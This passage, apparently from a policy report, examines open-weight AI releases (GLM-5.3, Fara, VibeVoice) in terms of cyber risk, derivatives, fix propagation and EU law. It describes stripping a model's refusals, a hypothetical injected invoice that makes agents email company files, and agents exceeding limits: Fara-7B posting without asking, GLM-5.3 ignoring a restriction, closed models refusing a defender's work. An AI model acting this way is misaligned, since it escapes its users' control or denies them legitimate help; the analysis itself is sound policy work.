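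Supporters of open release reply that closed models' safeguards also block people doing legitimate work. After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because leading American models had refused its requests, according to Axios. Z.ai argues that a world with open "attack surfaces" also needs an "open shield". Saxe is alarmed by GLM-5.2 but partly agrees, complaining that defenders could not get Mythos while attackers could get a nearly comparable open model. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, including some of UK AISI's.

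Cost matters to defenders as well. In UK AISI's tests, a full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. A small charity that wanted to check its software every week might be able to afford only the cheaper models. Those models are weaker and would find less, and criminals can use them at the same prices.

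The argument about power concerns more than security. Thinking Machines Lab fears that without strong open models, expertise in training and deploying AI will concentrate in a few companies, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let people adapt models to languages and regions that large developers neglect. These benefits are hard to weigh against the risk of a cyberattack, partly because they build up slowly.

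Some defenders also think the marginal risk is small. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. But the number of people who can find them matters as much as whether anyone can. A model that lets a mediocre hacker do an expert's work may lead to many more attacks even if it finds no new kind of bug.

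The disagreement depends largely on whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers can use them. A large software company may gain from an open model because it has staff who can run it and customers who install updates automatically. A town hospital with ten-year-old equipment gains much less and faces the same attackers. Developers could compromise by giving vetted defenders early access, but someone has to decide who qualifies, and Hugging Face's experience shows that legitimate defenders can be turned away.

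### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that fears about open models were exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible harm, and he thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more incidents as existing trends accelerated, but no sudden change in the level of risk.

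A run of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier argument but says he is "nervous about it" and is not a security expert. He expects a costly, forced change in how the whole industry maintains its software, and now thinks "fine" was the wrong word for it. He also gives more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He still distinguishes that instability from the collapse of public infrastructure, which has not happened.

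Lambert's best evidence is the number of steps between a flaw and harm. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get the victim to visit the page, which limits the damage from one exploit, although agents may become good at the remaining steps too.

The events of October can't settle the argument. A rise in disclosed flaws could mean that defenders are succeeding in finding them. Closed models with similar skills had also been in use since April, so it is hard to attribute the rise to open models. The best evidence would be a record of which models attackers used, but no provider keeps one when attackers run private copies. The lack of a catastrophe counts against the most extreme predictions, but it is less informative about whether delaying GLM-5.3's release by another two or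 three months would have prevented some of the damage.

### Proposals for tiered release

Developers have options between a closed service and a free download. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that a model's openness should depend on how well its developer has demonstrated its safety. Most models would stay fully open. If a powerful model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, as with UK Biobank's health data. Others could work with it in a sandbox without getting the weights. A few models might be too dangerous for any form of open access.

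The comparison with health data is imperfect because a partial leak of a medical database exposes only the people in that part, whereas a single leaked copy of the weights gives everyone the complete model. Verified downloads therefore require every recipient to protect the weights indefinitely. The proposal also leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes. These institutes can measure hacking ability quickly, as the Kimi K3 test showed, but they would still have to decide how much ability is too much.

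Tse and colleagues offer a more detailed scheme in their November 2026 framework, which sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | Form of release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone removes the safeguards | Full publication with documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra protection from developers and hosts | Staged release, vetted access or hosting only |
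| Red | Unacceptable | Suspended or postponed |

Under the framework, an assessor considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after retraining, and how well society could withstand the harm. Because a developer cannot control where a model runs or who misuses it once the weights are published, an open model should reach a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The framework also calls for developers to retrain the model as an attacker would before every open release of this kind, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Models more capable than the best closed ones need the most testing, while those well below them need only a simplified evaluation.

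The green zone's condition is the most useful part of the scheme, because it requires the developer to judge the model that attackers will actually have. The condition would be hard for GLM-5.3 to meet, given how cheaply Anthropic removed its refusals. The yellow zone is less convincing because it treats temporary restrictions, such as a staged release, as an alternative to lasting ones, such as access for vetted users only. A staged release that ends in a free download eventually gives everyone the same model, so it reduces the harm only if somebody fixes software, improves the model or learns something in the meantime.

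Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release, but its developer, Z.ai, helped write the framework. The framework also requires an overall judgement without giving a formula for combining its four considerations. Two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones, and a developer under commercial pressure could choose the more convenient one. Neither scheme can stop a company that ignores it. A single release by such a company also raises the baseline for everyone who measures marginal risk.

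### Why a weak agent could pass every tier

Microsoft's Fara models would probably pass both schemes easily. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier in dangerous fields, and Özcan and colleagues expect open access to remain suitable for most systems. Nobody has reason to think a nine-billion-parameter browser agent could take over a company network. Thinking Machines Lab's concern about accessibility might apply, since a small agent on an ordinary computer could fill in fraudulent forms cheaply. But people can already download UI-TARS, which refuses far fewer harmful tasks than Fara-7B, so Fara's marginal risk looks small.

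Passing a red-line test would not make Fara fit for production. Fara1.5-9B reached a correct final result in only about a third of WebTailBench tasks, and Fara-7B once published a post without asking. Tse and colleagues discuss accidents, such as safeguards that weaken during harmless retraining and flaws that spread from a popular model to many products, but their red lines concern dangers such as weapons and large-scale hacking. An agent could therefore repeatedly make mistakes such as booking the wrong hotel without coming close to a red line.

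The same success rate also means different things in the two kinds of test. A model that builds a complete exploit in 12% of attempts is a serious danger because an attacker can try again after a failure, while a booking agent with that success rate would be useless.

Conversely, a model like GLM-5.3 may be a very good programmer even if publishing it is hard to justify. Its hacking results would not show whether it follows instructions. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway, and got the right answers that way. Pogorelec reports that Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably the model obeys restrictions before giving it more access. Release testing does not replace such checks. Inkling's four outside testers looked for weapons knowledge, harm to vulnerable users and sabotage, but a hotel chain would still have to check for itself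 whether the agent gets the dates right.

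## What happens to copies, derivatives and fixes after release

Within days of a release, several versions of an open model circulate under almost the same name. A hotel chain testing GLM-5.3 therefore has to know whether it is running Z.ai's original files, a compressed copy, a retrained version or a model on somebody else's server. The weights pass easily from one party to the next, but warnings and fixes reach later users only if each party chooses to pass them on.

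### The first weeks of GLM-5.3

By 2 September, eight days after the release, noze had counted 94,403 downloads of the main model and 441,348 of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Hugging Face's record from a few days later gives 442,064 for the main model; the similarity to Flash's earlier figure is a coincidence. The main model's count had more than quadrupled, so Flash's early lead may not have lasted. These counts don't show how many companies use either model, because one firm may download the files repeatedly for its own servers, while a host may download them once and serve thousands of customers.

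The main model's files take up about 756 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Many people therefore use compressed versions, which store each number in the weights less precisely. By 2 September, a compressed version from Unsloth, which makes software for running and training models, had 74,544 downloads, about four-fifths as many as the original. noze also found three independent versions in one NVIDIA format and others in three more formats. Many of Unsloth's users may never have opened Z.ai's model page.

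Compression costs some quality. AesSedai, in *GLM-5.3-Flash-GGUF*, measured the loss as a change in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Flash takes up about 599 GiB before compression (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). At 224 GiB its perplexity was only 0.55% higher, and at 148 GiB it was 7% higher. At 106 GiB it was 33% higher, which means that the typical probability of the correct token had fallen from about 28% to 21%.

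Perplexity doesn't show whether an agent still stops before making a payment or resists an instruction hidden in an email. The 224 GiB version probably behaves much like the original. A company that chooses the 106 GiB version to save on hardware has good reason to repeat every test, especially for long tasks, where small losses of accuracy at each step add up.

The pages for these versions vary widely. Atomic Chat's *How to Run GLM-5.3 Locally* names Z.ai and the GLM-5.3 licence and lists the conversion steps. vcruz305's *GLM-5.3-Flash-GGUF* tells users to run the files on vcruz305's own modified version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, so they have to trust a stranger's software as well as the weights. Coder40-95's *GLM-5.3-GGUF* reproduces Unsloth's page under another account. That page also has a ready-made command for connecting the model to OpenClaw, with the options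 "accept-risk" and "skip-health" already filled in. A user who pastes in the command may never see the warnings that OpenClaw's maintainers wrote.

Hosts also moved quickly. Featherless offered Flash with a context window of 256,000 tokens, about a quarter of the model's maximum, and its listing for GLM-5.3 gives a limit of 32,000. A long agent run can exceed that limit, and the harness then has to shorten or drop part of the history. If it drops an instruction not to contact a supplier, the agent may do so, even though the weights are the same as Z.ai's. Featherless also advertises that it keeps no logs of requests, which protects customers' privacy but leaves the host with little to examine after an incident.

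The licence terms and the model's description can also change. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3-Flash* puts the company's own agreement ahead of the MIT licence, as with Kimi K2.5, and describes the model as "ready for commercial or non-commercial use". NVIDIA probably means that such use is permitted, but a buyer could easily read "ready" as a judgement of quality.

Fewer people can retrain a model of this size than can compress it, because retraining takes more hardware and skill. But Hugging Face's record links to an app with "xliberated" in its name, which suggests someone had removed GLM-5.3's refusals, though the name alone doesn't prove it.

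### What a derivative keeps and what it loses

| What the developer published | Compressed version | Retrained version | Hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Less precise | Altered | Original, compressed or retrained |
| Refusals and stopping | Probably similar, but need retesting | May weaken or disappear | Depend on the weights and set-up |
| Licence notice | Required | Required | Not required under MIT or Apache 2.0 |
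| Model card, label and warnings | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| System prompt and chat template | Often copied at the time of conversion | The adapter's choice | The host's choice |

Someone could retrain Fara1.5, upload the result without the words "research preview" or the advice about sandboxes, and still comply with the MIT licence.

Documentation tends to shrink from parent model to derivative. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked derivatives to their declared parent models. Where both had a model card, the parent's was about twice as long on average, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A shorter card isn't always worse, since someone who compresses a model can sensibly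 link to the original card instead of repeating it. But software that fills in a card from the training settings won't add a warning unless someone has written one.

Laufer and colleagues found that the derivative's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98% of 320,065 cases. Most changes were from restrictive licences towards more open ones. When a derivative dropped Google's Gemma licence, its new licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, although the Gemma licence requires people to pass on its terms. An MIT label on a derivative is therefore weak evidence that the original developer allowed unrestricted use.

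More licence terms are lost when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for programs that loaded any of about 9,000 popular models, checked that the code really used them, and compared the licences. In 35.5% of cases, the application had permissive terms that omitted restrictions in the model's licence. Applications kept licences written specifically for AI, many of which forbid certain uses, in only 0.4% of cases. These figures probably overstate the number of breaches. A program that downloads Llama when it starts does not contain a copy of Llama, so the programmer can release the program under an MIT licence without changing the model's terms. Even so, a company that read only the program's licence would not learn about the model's restrictions.

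A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), scanned the files of 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD) for licence texts and copyright notices. Only 171 of the models (4.2%) included the full licence text, and 132 (3.2%) had both the text and a copyright notice. Of 16,408 applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both. When a model had both, applications that used it preserved its notice in only 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%), though many of these applications may have loaded the model without distributing a copy.

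The audit warns that a label without the licence text may leave users with no clear permission. That risk seems small for most deployers, because a developer that tagged its own model "MIT" would probably struggle to convince a court that it had not meant to allow use. The gap between GitHub and Hugging Face may come from differences in site design. GitHub's users conventionally add a licence file, while Hugging Face's users mostly choose a licence in the model card's settings. If this difference explains much of the gap, Hugging Face could narrow it by changing its upload process.

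Deployers also struggle to trace where a model came from. Of the 1.9 million models in Jewitt and colleagues' initial set, only 29.6% named a base model and only 7.1% listed their training datasets. Some of the models that named no base must be originals with none to name. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) examined 87,639 chains from dataset to model to application in which all the licences were known. In 37.5% of them, at least one category of licence terms disappeared along the way. These are among the best-documented chains, so the figure may not apply to the rest.

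### The withdrawal of VibeVoice

Microsoft tried to withdraw VibeVoice-TTS, a model it had released under the MIT licence on 25 August 2025. The model could generate up to 90 minutes of speech in as many as four voices. A developer that regretted releasing an agent would face the same difficulties, although VibeVoice-TTS was not an agent itself.

The repository went offline about ten days later, and users created a public backup on 4 September. On 5 September Microsoft restored the page without the speech generator's code, saying that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft (2025) presented the shutdown as temporary in an early version of this statement, which survives in a copy on GitHub. In the current version, Microsoft says it has removed the code (*VibeVoice*, 2025). Neither version describes the misuse, so a company that had built VibeVoice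 into a product could not tell whether its own customers might be doing the same.

VibeVoice remained easy to find. Microsoft has disabled the online demonstration, but its page still links to the weights of a version with 1.5 billion parameters. *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* is Bezzam's converted copy of a larger version, and other users have added code for training the model on new voices. The MIT licence allows people to copy and modify the model in these ways. The licence does not say that this permission is irrevocable, so Microsoft could perhaps have tried to revoke it, but the company had no list of people to notify.

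Withdrawal may still have reduced misuse a little. Casper and colleagues note that a model can become much less accessible when its developer stops offering it, even though nothing reliably prevents people from using and sharing existing copies. Withdrawal might have deterred someone who wanted to fake a friend's voice as a joke, but a professional fraudster had more reason to look for the backup. Honest users were worse off because they now had to get the code from strangers.

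Microsoft had more influence over its next release, a smaller real-time version published in December 2025. It limited this version to a fixed set of voices, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked people who wanted custom voices to contact the company. Because Microsoft built in the limit before release, it applied to every copy unless someone found a way around it.

### How a fix would reach a deployer

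A researcher who finds a security flaw in ordinary software usually reports it privately to the maintainer, who fixes it and publishes a new version with an advisory listing the affected versions. Automated tools can then compare that list with what a company has installed and flag any version with a known flaw, though many companies still update late.

| Part of the software routine | Counterpart for open weights |
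|---|---|
| Version number | Hugging Face gives each state of a repository a unique code, which does not show whether a newer version is safer |
| List of components | Standards such as SPDX and CycloneDX can cover models, if adapters record what they used |
| Private reports | Some repositories have a security policy, including VibeVoice's |
| Public advisory | The developer can post on the model page or in its discussion threads |
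| Patch | New weights, a new chat template or a change to the harness |
| Automatic update | Works for software that fetches the latest files, but people must remake compressed and retrained versions |

The discussion page for GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face is a poor substitute for an advisory. A thread called "Behavioral problems" is listed between a thread asking whether the model is a tool of war and several that add benchmark results. Weeks after the release, somebody proposed a change to make the chat template work in llama.cpp, the software many compressed versions rely on. Z.ai's repository had also changed on 4 September, after noze counted the first compressed versions. That change may have been trivial, but people using those versions would get it only if the makers updated their files.

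Suppose a researcher discovers a sentence that, when hidden in an invoice, makes agents built on GLM-5.3 email a company's files to a stranger. Z.ai would be the obvious organisation to warn deployers, but it does not know who they are. The researcher could also tell the main hosts, Unsloth, the makers of popular harnesses, and CAISI. A deployer would probably hear about the flaw only if it followed one of these organisations. A deployer that had bought a product built on a retrained and renamed GLM-5.3, much as Cursor's customers unknowingly got Kimi, might read the warning and not realise that it applied.

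The flaw would also be harder to fix than a mistake in a program, which a programmer can often correct by changing a few lines of code. Nobody could find the faulty parameters by looking through all 753 billion in GLM-5.3. Z.ai would probably retrain the model on examples of the attack. This should make the attack succeed less often, but it might not stop every variation and could change other behaviour. Deployers would need to repeat their tests, and an insurer that had trained the old version on its claims forms would have to repeat that training.

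A developer can fix a model it hosts much faster than one whose weights it has released. Casper and colleagues recall that when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It cannot do this for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. Tse and colleagues note that updates to open weights work only if downstream developers voluntarily adopt them. As a hypothetical example, if a compressor, an adapter and a deployer each had an 80% chance of adopting a fix, the fix would reach only about half of the products at the end of the chain (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

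Fixing the harness is often quicker, because it is ordinary software and can be updated like any other. In the invoice example, its maker could require a person's approval before the agent sends a file to a new address. That would protect anyone running a compressed or retrained version of the model in that harness, even if Z.ai never changed the weights. The security flaw that researchers found in OpenClaw in January was an ordinary software flaw, and the University of Toronto was able to warn its users about it.

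### What the proposed remedies could reach

Better provenance records would mainly help when people who adapt a model are honest about its origin. If every derivative named its parent, as the safety card proposed by Chae and colleagues would require, a warning about GLM-5.3 could appear on the pages of all its derivatives. Hugging Face already builds family trees from the parents that people declare. The tree on L-Alchemyst's *GLM-5.3-GGUF* page shows 13 compressed versions made from one of Z.ai's two sets of files for the main model. Atomic Chat started from the other set, so a complete warning would have to cover derivatives of both.

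Adapters who want to hide a model's origins will leave the field blank. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) estimated that about 60% of more than 800,000 models had no card or a card with no useful information about their origins. Its partial answer is to work out the family tree by comparing the models' weights, and a hosting site could run such comparisons on everything people upload. This would not have exposed the link between Kimi and Composer 2, because Cursor kept Composer 2's weights private. Tse and colleagues also describe fingerprints, signals that a developer embeds in a model to recognise its derivatives, but these are harder to preserve once other people can alter the weights.

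A developer can sign its files with a private key so that anyone with the matching public key can check that they are genuine and unchanged. Users could then detect a copy of GLM-5.3 that someone had secretly altered, but the signature would not show that the original was safe. Z.ai's signature would also no longer match after legitimate compression, so Unsloth would have to sign its own compressed version and record which original it had used.

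Incident reports could reach deployers the developer does not know, if those deployers follow them. Tse and colleagues recommend shared early warnings, joint responses to incidents and monitoring of openly published derivatives. Reports would need more detail than Microsoft gave about VibeVoice. A useful report would identify the affected versions, the harness, the attack and a temporary fix, though publishing the exact attack before a fix existed would also help criminals. Incidents involving private copies could still go unreported, since the companies running them may not notice or may prefer to keep quiet.

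A support period would give deployers a date to plan around. If Z.ai promised security fixes for 18 months, an insurer using the model would know when to replace it. But the promise would cost Z.ai money, and most users of the free weights pay it nothing. Hosts are better placed to sell this support because they have paying customers and can update the model for all of them at once. Companies that run the weights themselves would still have to install each fix.

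Duties for hosting platforms could reach the most people with the least effort. Hugging Face can evidently restrict access to a repository or disable it, since its record for GLM-5.3 has fields for both. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub display upstream licences automatically, and they could do the same with safety warnings. Platforms could also require a named parent model and a security contact for any model above a certain number of downloads. Such a rule could cover much of the use without burdening every hobbyist, because downloads of compressed versions seem heavily concentrated, with tens of thousands for Unsloth's and a few hundred for some others.

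The case against such duties is that a platform can't properly investigate two million models, and the threat of penalties might lead it to remove useful ones on weak evidence. Uploaders could also move to a less careful site. A duty to pass on warnings from developers and recognised testers would be easier to meet than a duty to judge safety. Removal can also leave users of existing copies uninformed, because it takes away the one page where they might look for news. If Microsoft had replaced VibeVoice's code with a detailed notice on the first day, those users would have had somewhere to check.

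Even a prominent notice on the download page won't reach a company that downloaded the model's files and never went back. The program that loads the model could check a public list of known flaws each time it starts, much as software tools check packages. This would work for compressed and retrained versions if their makers had recorded which model they started from. A hospital that keeps its agent off the internet would need to assign someone to update the list by hand.

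## Who is responsible in law

Copies of an open model can remain in circulation after the warnings about it have disappeared, so somebody will eventually run a flawed agent and other people will lose money. Regulation sets duties in advance and lets an authority fine anyone who neglects them, while liability law determines who compensates the victims. The table shows how the main laws of both kinds stood in early December 2026 and how they treat a developer who releases an agent openly.

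| Law | Status | Does an open licence lighten the developer's duties? | Does an "experimental" label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in force, with high-risk rules from December 2027 | Yes, for most models and systems | Only if the work is genuinely research or has not reached the market |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force, the rest from December 2027 | Yes, if the developer does not monetise the software | Yes, for marked test versions and a limited time |
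| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Yes, outside commercial activity | Very little |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | Only for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | No general exemption |

### Open systems and open models under the AI Act

The EU AI Act treats models and systems separately. Hugging Face's guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) explains that a set of weights is a model, and becomes a system once somebody adds an interface or other components. The weights of Fara1.5 are therefore a model, which becomes a system when it runs in Microsoft's MagenticLite harness.

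The amended Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices or have transparency duties. The last exception applies to many agents because, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots and other interactive systems have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI since 2 August 2026. The Act therefore covers an MIT-licensed agent that chats with a shop's customers, but it may not cover one that tidies files in the background.

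The developer of a general-purpose model must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities, document the model for companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that an open release can remove both documentation duties and the need for a representative. The duties to follow a copyright policy and publish a training summary still apply, so Alibaba cannot avoid them by choosing Apache 2.0.

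To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, and must not monetise the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and share it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* summarises the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on these conditions. A licence fails if it allows only research or requires payment above a certain number of users, but it may contain specific, proportionate and non-discriminatory safety restrictions. Compulsory paid support also disqualifies a release, but optional paid services do not, so a company could probably sell hosted access to a model it also gives away.

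The guidelines would divide the licences now in use for agent models roughly as follows.

| Licence | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | Qualifies | No limits on use |
| Kimi K2.5 | Probably qualifies | Large products must display the model's name, and the Act's recitals accept a duty to give credit |
| Devstral 2 | Fails | Companies with high revenue need a commercial licence |
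| Kimi K3 | Probably fails | Many hosts need a separate agreement |
| GLM-5.3 | Doubtful | The security review may count as a safety term, but it depends on a host's revenue and not on the danger of a use |

The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a developer with an unusual licence takes some risk in relying on them.

The exemption removes the duty that would help a deployer most. The developer of a closed model must tell companies that build on it what tasks it is meant for and what it needs to run. A developer who chooses the MIT licence does not have to send those companies anything, but to qualify for the exemption it must publish usage information that covers the model's capabilities and limitations. A company that uploaded weights with an empty model card could therefore lose the exemption, which gives the card a little legal weight that it lacks under the licence.

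Article 25(4) will be almost impossible to follow. As reproduced in *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, it requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and help it needs. The exemption for suppliers of open-source tools does not cover suppliers of general-purpose models. A lender that built a high-risk credit system on Qwen would therefore need an agreement with Alibaba, even though it can download the weights without Alibaba knowing it exists.

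### Models with systemic risk

The open-source exemption disappears altogether for a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning one whose abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. A common estimate of the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters active at a time and D is the number of tokens in training. A model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2.5, would cross the line after about 52 trillion tokens (10²⁵ / (6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.2 × 10¹³).

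The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when it falls below the compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that designation, though the Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. In August 2025, Hugging Face's guide listed no openly licensed model with systemic risk. GLM-5.3 now looks like a candidate, because CAISI found its hacking ability close to that of the leading American models.

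The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Open weights make serious incidents hard to report, because the provider would learn of one involving a private copy only if somebody told it.

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Fines may be slow to come. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, expects to keep relying on technical talks with companies and to use its formal powers when those talks are not enough.

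### When an adapter becomes a provider

A company that retrains somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it changes the model significantly. In its guidelines, the Commission presumes a change is significant when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The company then has to document only its own changes.

Cursor would exceed this threshold. If the Kimi base accounted for only a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, as its executive said, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the Kimi base, or nine times the threshold. Composer 2 is also proprietary, so Cursor could not claim the open-source exemption.

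Microsoft's training of Fara1.5 probably falls far short of the computing threshold. If the nearly two million training samples averaged 10,000 tokens each, the formula above gives about 10²¹ operations for one pass with the nine-billion-parameter version. A company that adapts a model and cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original took may use a third of 10²³ operations as its threshold, about thirty times Microsoft's estimated total. On this reading, Alibaba, which trained the underlying Qwen model, is the model's provider, and Microsoft has no provider duties.

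The high threshold spares thousands of small developers a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals cheaply, and somebody who published such a version would fall far below a third of the original computing power, while a company that used a lot of computing power to make a model safer could exceed the threshold. Under the guidelines, it also matters whether a change affects the model's abilities or its systemic risk, so the Commission might argue that removing safeguards is enough. Its FAQ would make that difficult, because it restricts the category to exceptional cases above the one-third threshold.

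### What the label "research preview" changes

The AI Act gives no special status to a model labelled "research preview". Its two research exclusions depend on what the developer does. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

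The second exclusion will often stop applying once a model is available for public download. Under the guidelines, a developer acting in the course of a commercial activity places a model on the market by uploading it to a public repository, even at no charge. A university group that publishes weights alongside a paper may well stay outside the Act, but a large software company that suggests using its model to book travel would struggle to show that the model's only purpose was scientific.

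The boundary of commercial activity is unsettled. Hugging Face's guide cites a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act under which open-source software does not count as commercial if its maker does not monetise it, and suggests that the AI Act might work similarly. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of a Commission text, notes that stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on both research exclusions.

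A label has more effect through the Act's definition of a system's intended purpose, which covers statements in the instructions, technical documentation and advertising. A developer that writes "research only" in one place and "ready to ship" in another gives a regulator evidence of two purposes. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a provider with risk-management duties cannot ignore foreseeable commercial use.

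### High-risk uses and the deployer's duties

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the most demanding part of the AI Act. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. According to a 2025 working paper of the Council of the European Union, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the delay does not extend to the existing duties on general-purpose models.

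The amendments also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Openly licensed systems are not exempt. A provider breaches the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals make some allowance for open releases, since what a provider must do about later misuse depends partly on how it distributed the system. Other parts of the Act could use the same approach, under which developers must do more before publication and less afterwards.

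A company that only uses an AI system is a deployer, but the European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways it can become the provider of a high-risk one: putting its own name on the system, modifying it substantially, or changing its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If a recruitment agency used Fara1.5 to reject job applicants, it would be changing the purpose, because Microsoft's model card puts employment decisions out of scope. The agency would then have to manage the risks, keep records and prove accuracy itself. The original provider must normally help by supplying information, but Article 25 removes this duty if the provider clearly ruled out high-risk use, for example in a model card.

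The deployer of a high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. Some warnings that are only information today, such as advice to run an agent only in a sandbox, will therefore bind the deployer if they are part of the instructions for a high-risk system.

A deployer's duties are light outside high-risk uses. The Act used to require companies to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026, companies have only had to take measures to help staff learn about it, without having to guarantee any level of knowledge.

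*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that an agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the rules for high-risk systems. It recommends that providers start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The inventory would be useful even to a company with no high-risk system, because one action by an agent can trigger data protection or consumer law while another triggers no law at all.

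### Unfinished software under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products securely and handle vulnerabilities for a support period, usually of at least five years. A developer of a commercial agent would then have to provide this support.

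This is the one European law that gives direct effect to something like an "experimental" label. Article 4(3) stops member states from blocking unfinished software that does not yet comply, provided that its maker offers it only for as long as testing requires. A visible notice must state that the software does not comply and will not be available for purposes other than testing. The recitals give alpha and beta versions as examples, and under them the maker should assess the risks before release.

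A typical open agent release would have trouble meeting these conditions. Labelling the software a "research preview" does not make clear that it fails to comply with the Act. More seriously, an MIT licence permits every use indefinitely, which contradicts a notice that the software is for testing only. The developer could use a temporary test licence instead and switch to MIT once the product complied, but then the release would not be open during the test.

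Most hobbyists and researchers won't need the testing rule, because the manufacturer's duties don't cover open-source software that its maker does not monetise. The Act also creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source steward, for organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturer. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some incidents, but the authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act. This category would probably suit a non-profit that took over the maintenance of an agent harness.

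It is less clear whether weights qualify as free and open-source software. The Act defines such software partly by its openly shared source code, and, as with the Apache licence, it is uncertain what counts as a model's source. The duty on companies that sell finished products is clearer. A manufacturer must exercise due diligence over the components it builds in, including free ones, so a company that sells an accounting program containing an open agent has its own responsibility for the agent's security.

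### Software as a product

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The new version of the directive expressly counts software as a product, whether people download it or use it through the cloud. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older products.

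Free and open-source software is outside the directive if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the free part too. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also be liable as a manufacturer. The recitals also exclude source code itself. A developer might argue that model weights alone are closer to source code than to a working program, but courts have not yet settled the question.

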